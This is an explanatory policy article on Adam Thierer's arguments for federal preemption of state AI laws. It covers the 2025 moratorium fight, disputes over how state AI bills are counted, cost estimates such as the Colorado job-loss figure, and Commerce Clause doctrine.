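# Adam Thierer's case for federal preemption of state AI laws

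## Who Adam Thierer is and how the preemption fight unfolded

Adam Thierer is an American technology-policy analyst and a resident senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington. Since 2024 he has argued that state legislatures are writing too many rules for artificial intelligence and that Congress should override a large part of them. He calls the result a "patchwork" of many differing state and local AI rules that bind the same firms at once. Republican leaders in Congress and the Trump administration also began pushing for federal preemption in 2025. By December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules. The attempt that got furthest ended when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

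### Career and outlook

According to the Improve the News Foundation's *Adam Thierer*, his earlier employers include the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute and the Mercatus Center, all of which favour free markets. He was also president of the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a market-oriented think tank on the digital economy, until it closed in September 2010. Part of its funding came from the digital media and communications industry. It supported a tax moratorium for internet commerce, and Thierer later offered such a moratorium as a model for AI.

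His 1999 book, *The Delicate Balance*, already contains half of his argument about AI. As he restated it for the R Street Institute (2025), federalism is not the same as states' rights. Under the Articles of Confederation, the national government could do little to stop states from raising trade barriers against one another, so the framers of the Constitution gave Congress responsibility for interstate commerce. Congress then used that power, to varying degrees, to override conflicting state laws on railroads, pharmaceuticals, finance, aviation and the internet, and Thierer wants it to do the same for AI.

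The other half is "permissionless innovation", the title of a 2016 book by Thierer. According to the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he holds that experimentation should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted law should deal with specific abuses. The opposite is a precautionary default, under which developers must show that a product is safe before releasing it.

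Thierer wants AI rules to be both national and light. A person could instead want strict national rules, or light rules set by the states, and much of the later argument in Congress was among people who agreed with him on only one of the two points.

Thierer now works at R Street. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a filing to a House working group, Thierer (2025) described it as a nonprofit, nonpartisan organisation that promotes free markets and "limited, effective government". He has served on an AI commission of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supported the 2025 moratorium.

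### Preemption, moratorium and the Commerce Clause

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly by saying so in a statute. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, an example Thierer often cites, it barred any state or local rule that has the effect of prohibiting a company from providing telecommunications service. Preemption can also be implied, as when federal regulation covers a field so completely that courts find no room for state law.

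Thierer's "learning period moratorium" would have governments hold off on new AI-specific rules for a limited time while policymakers study the technology. A moratorium that binds the states is a kind of preemption. Under express preemption, as Frazier and Thierer (2025) describe it in *1,000 AI Bills*, Congress would replace state rules with a uniform national standard, whereas a moratorium doesn't require one. In both cases, Thierer would leave in place generally applicable laws, such as consumer-protection and civil-rights statutes, that cover AI without singling it out.

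He offers two precedents for a learning period. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states and localities from placing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 limited regulation of private human spaceflight, and that limit runs until 2028. Neither is a close match, because the space law restricted federal regulators rather than states, and the internet law restricted states only on taxes, a far narrower subject than all AI-specific rules.

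Congress would draw its authority for either measure from the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which lets it regulate commerce among the states. Courts also read the clause as containing an implied limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, that bars states from discriminating against or unduly burdening interstate commerce even where Congress has not acted. Much of Thierer's complaint against California is that its laws affect conduct in other states, known as extraterritorial effect. Many of the leading AI developers are in California, so he argues that a rule on how they build models there is in practice a rule for the whole country.

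### The state laws he objects to most

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety obligations on developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) and created a state body to administer those obligations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. California later enacted a milder successor, SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups SB 53 with two other state frontier laws. All three share the core requirements of transparency, written safety frameworks and incident reporting.

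Colorado's SB24-205 is a different kind of law. It addresses algorithmic discrimination, which is unfair treatment by AI systems that play a part in "consequential decisions" about people, and it places duties of care on the companies that develop or deploy such systems. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 while warning that state laws of this kind could produce "a complex compliance regime", and Thierer has repeatedly quoted that warning. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also called the law sweeping, though they noted that other states had so far declined to copy it. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026, and Colorado lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement.

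New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers frontier developers. When Frazier and Thierer attacked it in May 2025, it was still a bill and would have required each qualifying company to undergo a yearly third-party inspection. They worried less about one inspection than about several states each requiring their own, with different auditors applying different measures. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier laws.

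### From a think-tank essay to the Senate floor

The R Street Institute published the moratorium proposal in May 2024, just after Polis signed the Colorado law. R Street counted over 700 federal and state AI proposals at the time. Under the plan, Congress would block any new general-purpose AI regulator, any licensing scheme and any open-ended liability for algorithms, along with state and local rules that interfered with a national market. The moratorium would thus have restricted the federal government as well as the states. The plan included exceptions for education, insurance and law enforcement, and if no national framework proved workable, the states were to agree on light rules among themselves. That fallback suggests that Thierer cares more about keeping rules light than about making them national.

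Within weeks, Thierer took his case to Congress in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (2024), his testimony to the Joint Economic Committee on 4 June. That December, a bipartisan House task force published a long report on AI policy. In a Lawfare podcast, *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI's Report* (2024), he complained that the task force had not dealt adequately with the patchwork of state AI laws.

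On another Lawfare podcast, *Adam Thierer on the AI Regulatory Landscape*, released on 1 April 2025, Thierer acknowledged the difficulty of preempting state law on a general-purpose technology, asking "exactly how the hell do you do that". AI touches every sector, so any definition broad enough to cover the state laws he dislikes risks covering many others. Frontier models seemed easier to him because Congress could define them by a numerical threshold.

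Two days later Thierer filed his comments with the data privacy working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. He preferred comprehensive preemption but doubted that Congress could agree on it, so he proposed the moratorium as an alternative. At a minimum, he wrote, a moratorium should stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models, and Congress should also consider using it against new AI-discrimination laws like Colorado's.

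The Lawfare article with Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, followed on 9 May 2025, when the count had reached 1,000 bills. Frazier and Thierer acknowledged that Congress might eventually add some light federal rules, such as minimum transparency standards for frontier systems, but they called such details "secondary" to taking the power away from the states at once. Their opponents would criticize them for putting preemption first and leaving federal safeguards for later, if they came at all.

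House Republicans were by then moving a moratorium of their own as part of H.R. 1, the tax and spending bill that President Trump called "one big, beautiful bill". The moratorium would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. It went further than R Street's proposal by covering existing laws as well as new ones, but fell short of it by placing no comparable restraint on federal regulators.

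Thierer supported it all the same. On 21 May he told a House subcommittee that a moratorium would give innovators "some breathing space". His written testimony warned of combined pressure from European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of state mandates. Another witness, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the proposal "flies in the face of common sense". The House passed H.R. 1 the next morning by 215 votes to 214 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). The vote was on the whole bill, including taxes and immigration, so it is weak evidence of House members' views on AI.

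The Senate Commerce Committee's text of 5 June made the ten-year pause a condition on $500 million of new broadband money instead of a flat ban, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Opposition came from both parties. A majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to Congress against it, as did parents whose children had died after encountering harms online.

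Over the last weekend of June, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's chairman, negotiated a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. It would shorten the pause to five years and exempt certain state laws on child safety and on the imitation of artists' voices, an issue that mattered to Nashville's music industry. Critics pointed out that even these laws could lose their exemption if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn abandoned the deal on the evening of 30 June, citing problems with its language, and joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision.

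The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 in the early hours of 1 July 2025. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no. The count appears in both the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* and the Associated Press report *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025).

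The vote count overstates the opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted to strike the provision once the deal had collapsed, and he maintained that the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group on the winning side, also thought the moratorium might have survived a vote just hours earlier. He objected that Congress would have stopped the states "while offering nothing in return at the federal level".

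### The White House steps in

On 18 September 2025 Thierer testified again, before a House Judiciary subcommittee, at a hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" According to the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, he now asked for express preemption of two kinds of state law, those on frontier models and those requiring audits or impact assessments for algorithmic bias. His April filing had targeted the same two kinds.

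Congressional Republicans next tried to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential to pass. They began on 20 November, two days after Trump called for "one Federal Standard" (Bullock, 2025, *AI Federalism*). Thierer backed the attempt in his late-November essay for the R Street Institute. He suggested pairing a revised pause with federal action on some of the states' concerns, including model safety, chatbots and children, which partly addressed Steyer's complaint.

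House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the preemption language, and Republicans such as Marjorie Taylor Greene and Thomas Massie opposed it as federal overreach. In the Senate, where a separate bill would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) counted Blackburn and Josh Hawley among the opponents. Negotiators left preemption out of the defence bill's final text.

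Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so he worked through federal agencies. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws could then lose broadband money. He also told two other agencies to look for grounds to override state rules under existing federal authority.

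*Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reported that by 22 June 2026 only the Justice Department had met its deadline, by creating the task force on 9 January. Commerce had still not published its list. Thierer had discussed this kind of executive action in November, but said the best solution was for Congress to act itself.

The White House came to share this view. In its National Policy Framework of 20 March 2026, it asked Congress, among other things, to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" (quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, 2026). Blackburn, who had sunk the moratorium, released a draft bill that month that would override conflicting state laws.

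On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would preempt state rules on AI model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group immediately objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Valerie Foushee, a fellow Democrat and co-chair of a House commission on AI, denounced "any and all efforts" to preempt the states.

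Thierer spent part of that month arguing against a preemption deal. According to press reports, the White House was offering technology companies some preemption in return for their support of several online-safety bills. In the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026), Thierer and his colleague Josh Withrow told everyone involved to refuse. They expected the deal to produce "Swiss cheese" preemption that left existing state rules in place, and to add new federal regulation of speech. His support for national rules therefore depends on their terms, which fits the fallback in R Street's 2024 proposal.

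By late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The president can veto any AI bill they pass, and his administration prefers light regulation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) saw this as an opening for a modest compromise. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) also thought a federal standard was possible, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

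Thierer was gloomier in the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (4 November 2026). He forecast that a Democratic Congress would probably not produce a comprehensive AI law and would put more effort into investigations and subpoenas than into working with the White House. Meanwhile, he expected states to keep legislating, with many more bills on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, a new class of mandates for robots, and tougher conditions on data centres. He expected the heaviest burden to fall on smaller companies that build applications.

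## How many state AI bills there are and what they cost

Thierer's evidence for a patchwork starts with the number of AI bills that legislatures are considering. In March 2024, Thierer (2024) warned a House subcommittee of a "confusing patchwork of conflicting mandates" in *White House Overreach on AI*, but gave no total. R Street's moratorium plan that May put the number at more than 700 proposals, for which Thierer linked to MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation for business clients. More than 100 of these were federal, so the states accounted for roughly 600. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counted 635 state bills in all of 2024, compared with fewer than 200 in 2023.

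### From 700 bills to 1,500

Frazier and Thierer announced the widely repeated figure of 1,000 bills on 9 May 2025, and added that legislators were introducing "almost eight" AI bills a day. Their arithmetic is right, since 1,000 bills over the first 129 days of the year is 7.75 a day. But most state legislatures do their work in the first half of the year, so that pace did not last. It would have produced about 2,800 bills by the end of 2025. MultiState's total late in the year was 1,136, according to Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group.

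In his September 2025 testimony, *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer cited more than 1,000 AI bills, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. His November essay for the R Street Institute, *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance*, raised the total to over 1,100, which matches MultiState's count, and attributed the figure to "one AI-bill tracking service".

Counts of state AI bills for 2026 vary widely by source. In March, Thierer was still citing more than a thousand on the podcast DC EKG's *State AI Laws, Preemption and Health Innovation with Adam Thierer* (2026), while David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said 1,200. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reported on 20 March that the count by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) had only just passed 800. By the summer, the law firm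 Goodwin's *Congress, State Lawmakers Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) and the startup lobby Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) both cited more than 1,500.

### What the totals include

Thierer has never claimed that all these bills are harmful. He and Frazier praised bills that study how government uses AI, bills that promote it, and Montana's new "right to compute" law, which protects access to computing power. They also claimed that "most" state AI bills try to regulate preemptively, but the data make this doubtful. *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026), from the University of Florida Public Utility Center, counted 223 bills on the public sector's own use of AI, the largest group, and 113 on consumer protection, the second largest.

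Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reviewed the supposed 1,000 state AI bills in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”*. Adler judged that about 40% were not really about AI, and that about 90% of the rest placed no specific requirement on AI developers. That leaves about 60 bills. Adler would be surprised if more than about 40 mattered for frontier AI in a given year.

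Adler's test is too narrow to settle the argument with Thierer, who also objects to duties on companies that only use AI, such as those in Colorado. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) includes such duties and counts 210 bills that could directly or indirectly affect private-sector development and use of AI, about a fifth of the headline total.

Dean Ball has written with Thierer on state AI rules and has called for federal preemption of state AI safety laws. But he granted in Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* that the vast majority of the 2025 state AI bills were harmless.

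### One year, from bill to binding rule

State legislators introduced 1,136 AI bills in 2025, and 136 of them (12%) became law, according to MultiState. The company's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) found that only 26 of the 136 placed a mandate on private developers (organisations that build AI systems) or deployers (businesses that use them). The other 110 (81% of the laws) mostly governed public agencies or deepfakes, or contained no mandate, as with a budget line for AI in schools.

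Sixteen of the 26 laws applied to deployers, usually in one narrow trade or use: five covered healthcare, three chatbots, two algorithmic pricing, and one food delivery. About ten applied to developers. The narrow ones covered chatbots that pose as health professionals or act as companions, and the prominent broad one was California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act was awaiting the governor's signature when MultiState published, and became law before the end of the year. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were the only two laws on frontier models to come out of that year's more than 1,100 bills.

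Hayden uses these numbers and adds a count over a longer period. Of the 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025, Hayden found that 33 (12%), from 12 states, had rules specific to developers, deployers or both. Readers can easily confuse this figure with MultiState's 12%, which is a share of introduced bills. Hayden's count also depends on a strict reading of what regulates a company, since the same report lists 69 consumer-protection laws.

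Winters and Weiland (2025) disputed Thierer's prediction that California and New York would now "take the lead in shaping national AI policy". They wrote *Debunking The Deregulators* for the Consumer Federation of America on the day of his September testimony, citing a Vanderbilt University database of 1,065 bills active in 2025. Governors had signed 219 of them, 62% of the signed bills came from states that Trump won in 2024, and California ranked only twelfth.

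This reply is weaker than it looks. The data stop at 11 August, a month before California's legislature finished for the year and before SB 53 became law. Winters and Weiland also count every signed AI bill alike, whether it funds a study or binds a company, though they criticize the 1,000-bill figure for the same flaw. Their better evidence is a second tracker, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which covers only bills that apply generally to private organisations. Six of its 56 bills had passed.

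States have since introduced more AI bills but enacted fewer. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reports that New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states enacting them fell from 39 to 29. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have played a part, though ten of the states without a new AI law were still in session. Introductions rose by about a third over the same period, so the number of bills in a legislature is a poor guide to how many laws it will pass.

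### Why the trackers disagree

Estimates of how many AI laws states enacted in 2025 range from about 100 to 219, including laws that don't bind companies. The low figure comes from the NCSL, as reported in the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* (2025). Goodwin reports that Stanford researchers counted 150.

| Tracker | What it covers in 2025 | Bills | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, in Winters and Weiland | Any AI bill active by 11 August | 1,065 | 219 |
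| New York University, in Brennen | AI laws over the full year, without data-centre laws | not given | 159 |
| MultiState | AI-related bills, including driverless cars and facial recognition | 1,136 | 136 |
| NCSL, in Cato Institute | AI-focused bills | over 1,000 | about 100 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills likely to affect private industry, to October | 210 | 11, with 9 awaiting a governor |
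| IAPP, in Winters and Weiland | General rules for private organisations, to July | 56 | 6 |

Most of the gap between the counts comes from what they include. MultiState includes driverless cars, while Hayden leaves them out but includes 43 budget laws that contain some AI funding. New York University lists data centres separately. Timing also matters, because a summer count misses the bills California's governor signs in the autumn. Some totals also include bills in Congress or cover several years. For example, the ACLU (2026), working with Brown University, analysed 1,804 state and federal bills from 2023 to mid-April 2025.

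The trackers are all correct, and Thierer's totals accurately measure political interest. But the 26 laws are far more useful than the 1,136 bills as evidence of the rules a company must follow in several states.

### Conflicting definitions

Even a few laws could be a heavy burden, especially if a large state's rule applies to companies everywhere. The content of the laws therefore matters more than their number, and Thierer's main complaint is about their definitions. In his September testimony he warned of dozens of definitions of "high risk" AI and of a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision". Bills also sort companies into developers, deployers, distributors and integrators, and sometimes define "artificial intelligence" differently. A company selling hiring software might count as a developer in one state and a distributor in another, with different paperwork in each.

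Part of this is a complaint about vagueness. According to the Reason Foundation's *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers*, the Colorado law did not explain how much AI must contribute to a decision before the law applies, so a tool that filters out incomplete job applications might have created liability. *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025), which Thierer cites, describes a California bill so broad that the State Water Board feared it would cover Excel workbooks. These are good reasons to draft laws more carefully, but Congress can write a vague definition too, and it would apply in all fifty states.

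Adler asked critics to point to actual contradictions between state laws instead of implying them by citing the number of bills. Thierer's 2025 testimony and essays list terms that vary from state to state, but do not name two enacted laws that a company cannot obey at once. A company can usually comply with differing laws by following the strictest, although it has to pay someone to work out which one that is.

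Frazier and Thierer describe a working group of state lawmakers from more than 45 states that set out to write a uniform AI discrimination law. By November 2025, Thierer was objecting that the states still could not agree on common terms. Since then, the broad discrimination bills that relied on these terms have largely failed. Brennen calls this a "near total collapse" and counts Colorado's decision to scale back its law as part of it. Narrower laws remain. Hayden counts 26 laws in 14 states on high-risk automated decisions and algorithmic discrimination, some of which apply only to government.

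### Polis's warnings and the load on small firms

In the signing statement that Thierer often quotes, Polis, a Democrat, also wrote that a patchwork of state rules could "tamper innovation and deter competition", and he asked Congress for "a needed cohesive federal approach". In 2025 he backed the federal moratorium and called a special session to rework the law, but legislators only delayed it until 30 June 2026. Thierer quotes two other Democratic governors, Ned Lamont of Connecticut and Kathy Hochul of New York, on the trouble with each state making its own rules.

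The worry is somewhat more credible because governors from the party more inclined to regulate share it. But they were making predictions, and they did not always act on them. Polis signed the Colorado law, and New York enacted the RAISE Act within months of Hochul's remark. Polis also wanted the moratorium to give Congress time for "a true 50-state solution to smart AI protections", which may mean more federal regulation than Thierer would accept.

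The argument that new rules burden small firms more than large ones is plausible, because legal advice costs much the same whether a company has ten employees or ten thousand. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer put the legal fees for a simple change to a startup's privacy policy at more than $6,000. Engine gives the example of a startup with users in a dozen states, which may face a dozen sets of obligations. But the argument doesn't apply to every law Thierer wants to preempt. SB 53 covers large frontier developers, and Colorado's law had exceptions for small businesses.

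Larger cost figures exist, but they mostly measure something other than the cost of state AI laws. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, puts the cost to small businesses in California at nearly $16,000 a year, which includes new privacy and cybersecurity requirements. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, predicted costs of billions of dollars across the economy. Rinehart studied California privacy rules and a federal reporting rule, and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours compliance would take (*How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, another posting of the article). The chatbots' estimates were well above the official ones. Rinehart took this as a sign that officials underestimate costs, but it could equally mean that chatbots overestimate them.

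### The Colorado estimate

In his November essay, Thierer cited an analysis by the Common Sense Institute, a free-market research group, which estimated that Colorado's AI law could lead to the loss of 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in economic output by 2030. By comparison, Colorado added 22,100 jobs in 2024.

The Common Sense Institute (2025) reached this result by assuming the law would raise production costs by 1% in six industries: finance, housing, healthcare, education, insurance and legal services. Its analysts entered the 1% into REMI, a commercial model of regional economies, which calculated the effects on prices, investment and employment. They chose 1% as a conservative figure, partly because data were scarce and partly to show that even a small increase could do significant damage. They did not derive it from compliance costs. If the true increase were 0.1%, the job losses would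 presumably be far smaller.

The same report contains an estimate based more closely on what the law requires. The analysts assumed that employers would spend 5% to 10% more on human-resources technology, at a cost of up to $99.4 million across the state, and the model projected 1,480 fewer jobs in 2030. This estimate covers only the use of AI in employment decisions, so it is not a full alternative to the 40,000 figure, but it gives some idea of how much the result depends on the starting assumption.

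Frazier and Thierer have also cited a separate figure from the report, a loss of 30,359 jobs and $5.5 billion in the technology sector. The analysts based this figure on a study of venture capital in Europe after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, which found a 39.6% drop in the money raised in an average deal. They first applied that drop to Colorado's venture capital and estimated a loss of 764 jobs, which they called "a more likely scenario" than their minimum of 328. They then applied roughly the same percentage to the whole technology sector's contribution to growth, which made the estimated job loss 40 times as large. The analysts wrote that losses "could reach as high as" this number, while Frazier and Thierer wrote that the analysis "forecasts" it.

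The analysts left out most effects on consumers, including any benefit from less discrimination. They also modelled only one state's law. Their estimate, even if correct, is a cost of strict regulation, and a federal law with the same requirements would impose much of it nationwide. It does not measure the extra cost of rules that differ between states, which preemption is supposed to remove.

The Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2026) has since published a claim that the law's passage helped set off a "tech-exodus", along with the 30,000-job estimate. A court blocked enforcement before the law's start date, so any companies that left because of the law did so in anticipation of enforcement. Their departure would be a real economic cost of uncertainty, though many other things affect where a company invests.

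### Investment and convergence

AI investment boomed in 2025, even as states proposed AI bills. Thierer reported that firms were on course to spend $400 billion on AI infrastructure that year, and cited a Morgan Stanley forecast of nearly $3 trillion in private AI investment through 2028. He argues that a patchwork of state laws "could slow or even reverse these positive trends". The boom doesn't disprove this, since many of the laws were new or not yet in force, and giant companies' spending on data centres is a poor guide to how the laws affect a ten-person startup. But it does mean that the harm he describes was still a forecast, at least for the industry as a whole.

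His critics also argue that the states are converging. Hayden finds that Republican and Democratic states have the same concerns, including transparency, child safety and human control over important decisions, and rejects Sacks's description of fifty states going in fifty directions. But Hayden accepts that a well-drafted federal preemption law could be useful. Laws on companion chatbots are the best test so far of whether the states are converging. Brennen counts 14 new laws on these chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, six in Democratic-controlled states and eight in Republican-controlled ones. Most build on the laws California and New York passed in 2025, and require warnings that the chatbot is not human and protocols for users at risk of self-harm.

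Thierer had predicted the opposite, a "crazy-quilt of conflicting and confusing chatbot policies", in a comment quoted in the R Street Institute's *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action*. Given the shared models, that prediction is too strong. But he has a point about the details, because states that share a concern can still write different rules. Brennen found that Republican-backed bills were more likely to require stronger forms of age verification and parental supervision. A small chatbot company with users in states with different rules may therefore need different sign-up systems, or one strict enough for all of them.

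## Whether AI rules belong to Congress or the states

Even if state AI laws are costly, that alone doesn't mean Congress should override them. Thierer argues for preemption on constitutional grounds, most fully in his September 2025 testimony and his November essay for the R Street Institute.

### From the Articles of Confederation to Sacramento

Thierer starts from the trade barriers that states raised under the Articles of Confederation. The framers gave Congress the power to end those barriers. In his essay for the R Street Institute, he treats that power as a duty too, which Congress fails to meet if it lets the barriers return.

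Thierer next points out that AI services cross state lines. He says AI systems also become more effective and valuable as more people use them, so splitting up the national market makes them worse. A company that sells one model everywhere will find it hard to follow a strict rule only in California, and will probably follow it in every state. Thierer says this is known as the "Sacramento effect", after California's capital. He thinks California has already set national standards this way on the environment, labour and data privacy. He concludes that Congress should act at once and not wait for courts to decide which state laws are unconstitutional.

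Thierer also uses the Sacramento effect to answer a common defence of state regulation, that states are laboratories that try different policies and learn from one another. He cites a 1997 article by the law professor Dan Burk, who argued that no state can try regulating less if online services everywhere follow the strictest state. This is a good point for rules that companies cannot confine to one state, but other states could still learn from how a strict rule works out in California.

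Thierer's comparison with the 1780s is weaker. The barriers he describes were protectionist, whereas Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* finds that no significant state AI law treats in-state and out-of-state businesses differently. These laws may still be costly outside the state that passed them, but that is not the problem he says the framers faced.

### One state's rule or fifty

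The Sacramento effect is a different complaint from the patchwork, in which companies face too many rules. If every company followed California, there would be no patchwork, but they would all be following a rule written by legislators whom most Americans cannot vote out. The remedies differ too, because a federal law that copied California's would end the patchwork but leave the whole country under the rule Thierer dislikes.

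Both complaints can still be right if they apply to different laws. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so one state's rule about how it builds that model has effects in every state. An employer that uses hiring software can follow one procedure in Denver and another in Los Angeles, so different state rules about use add to the number of procedures it has to follow.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions, both due to take effect on 1 January 2027. California's rules apply only when a system substantially replaces human judgement, and only to businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or data. Colorado's new law also covers systems that guide or assist a decision, provided they materially influence it, and has no exemption for small organisations. California generally requires businesses to offer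 people either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human, while Colorado requires an explanation after an adverse decision and a chance to correct wrong data.

A company can obey both California's and Colorado's rules, but complying with California's is not enough to comply with Colorado's. This is a real patchwork, though so far a small one. SB 53, California's frontier-model law, is closer to the Sacramento effect, in which California sets the standard for other states, because a developer can publish one safety framework and use it nationwide.

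### Whether Congress may preempt

Both sides of the federalism debate often conflate three questions: whether Congress has the power to override state AI laws, whether courts would strike those laws down if Congress did nothing, and whether Congress should step in.

Congress almost certainly has the power to preempt state AI laws. The main argument against this relies on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution doesn't give to the federal government. Hester and Marcus (2025) made this argument in *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees*, which appeared in Lawfare ten days after Frazier and Thierer's article did. Katie Fry Hester is a Democratic state senator in Maryland, and Gary Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University. Their article argues against the ten-year moratorium in the House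 bill and doesn't mention Frazier or Thierer. They adapted it from an open letter that seven other state legislators, all Democrats, had also signed.

Hester and Marcus argue that a moratorium on enforcing any state AI law infringes on the powers reserved to the states. They expected its defenders to respond that AI is part of interstate commerce, and predicted that "years of lawsuits will ensue". That response is strong because the Constitution explicitly gives Congress power over interstate commerce, so the Tenth Amendment doesn't reserve that power to the states.

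A narrower, more serious version of the objection rests on the Supreme Court's anti-commandeering doctrine, under which Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. In Murphy v. NCAA (2018), the Court used this doctrine to strike down a federal law that stopped states from authorising sports betting. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins interpret the ruling to mean that Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors. The House moratorium restricted what states could enforce but set no rules for AI companies, so it was vulnerable to this objection.

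Careful drafting might solve the problem. In the same case, the Court treated a 1978 statute barring states from regulating airline prices and routes as valid preemption because, in substance, the statute gave airlines a right to make those choices without state control. Congress could try to write a similar right for AI developers. The doctrine limits how Congress can preempt state AI laws, but probably doesn't prevent it from doing so.

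### Whether courts would strike down state AI laws

Thierer told the House subcommittee that courts "have been clear" that a state law may be unconstitutional if its costs to interstate commerce substantially outweigh its benefits within the state. He cited *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, a post by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. In the post, a16z acknowledges that a recent Supreme Court ruling narrowed the doctrine.

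Courts are hardest on laws that discriminate against other states, which the main AI laws don't do. For other laws they use a balancing test from Pike v. Bruce Church (1970), under which a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". A challenger therefore has to show more than a burden somewhat larger than the benefits. In Pike, the Court ruled for a melon grower that Arizona had ordered to pack its cantaloupes inside the state, which would have meant building a packing plant for about $200,000.

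According to *Dormant Commerce Clause*, an article on state antitrust laws, Pike challenges have done best against rules for transport and national sports leagues, where the burden of differing state rules is easy to see. An older transport case, Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines (1959), shows the kind of conflict that persuades judges. Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck could not legally drive through both states without changing them. The varying definitions that Thierer complains of do not create such a direct conflict.

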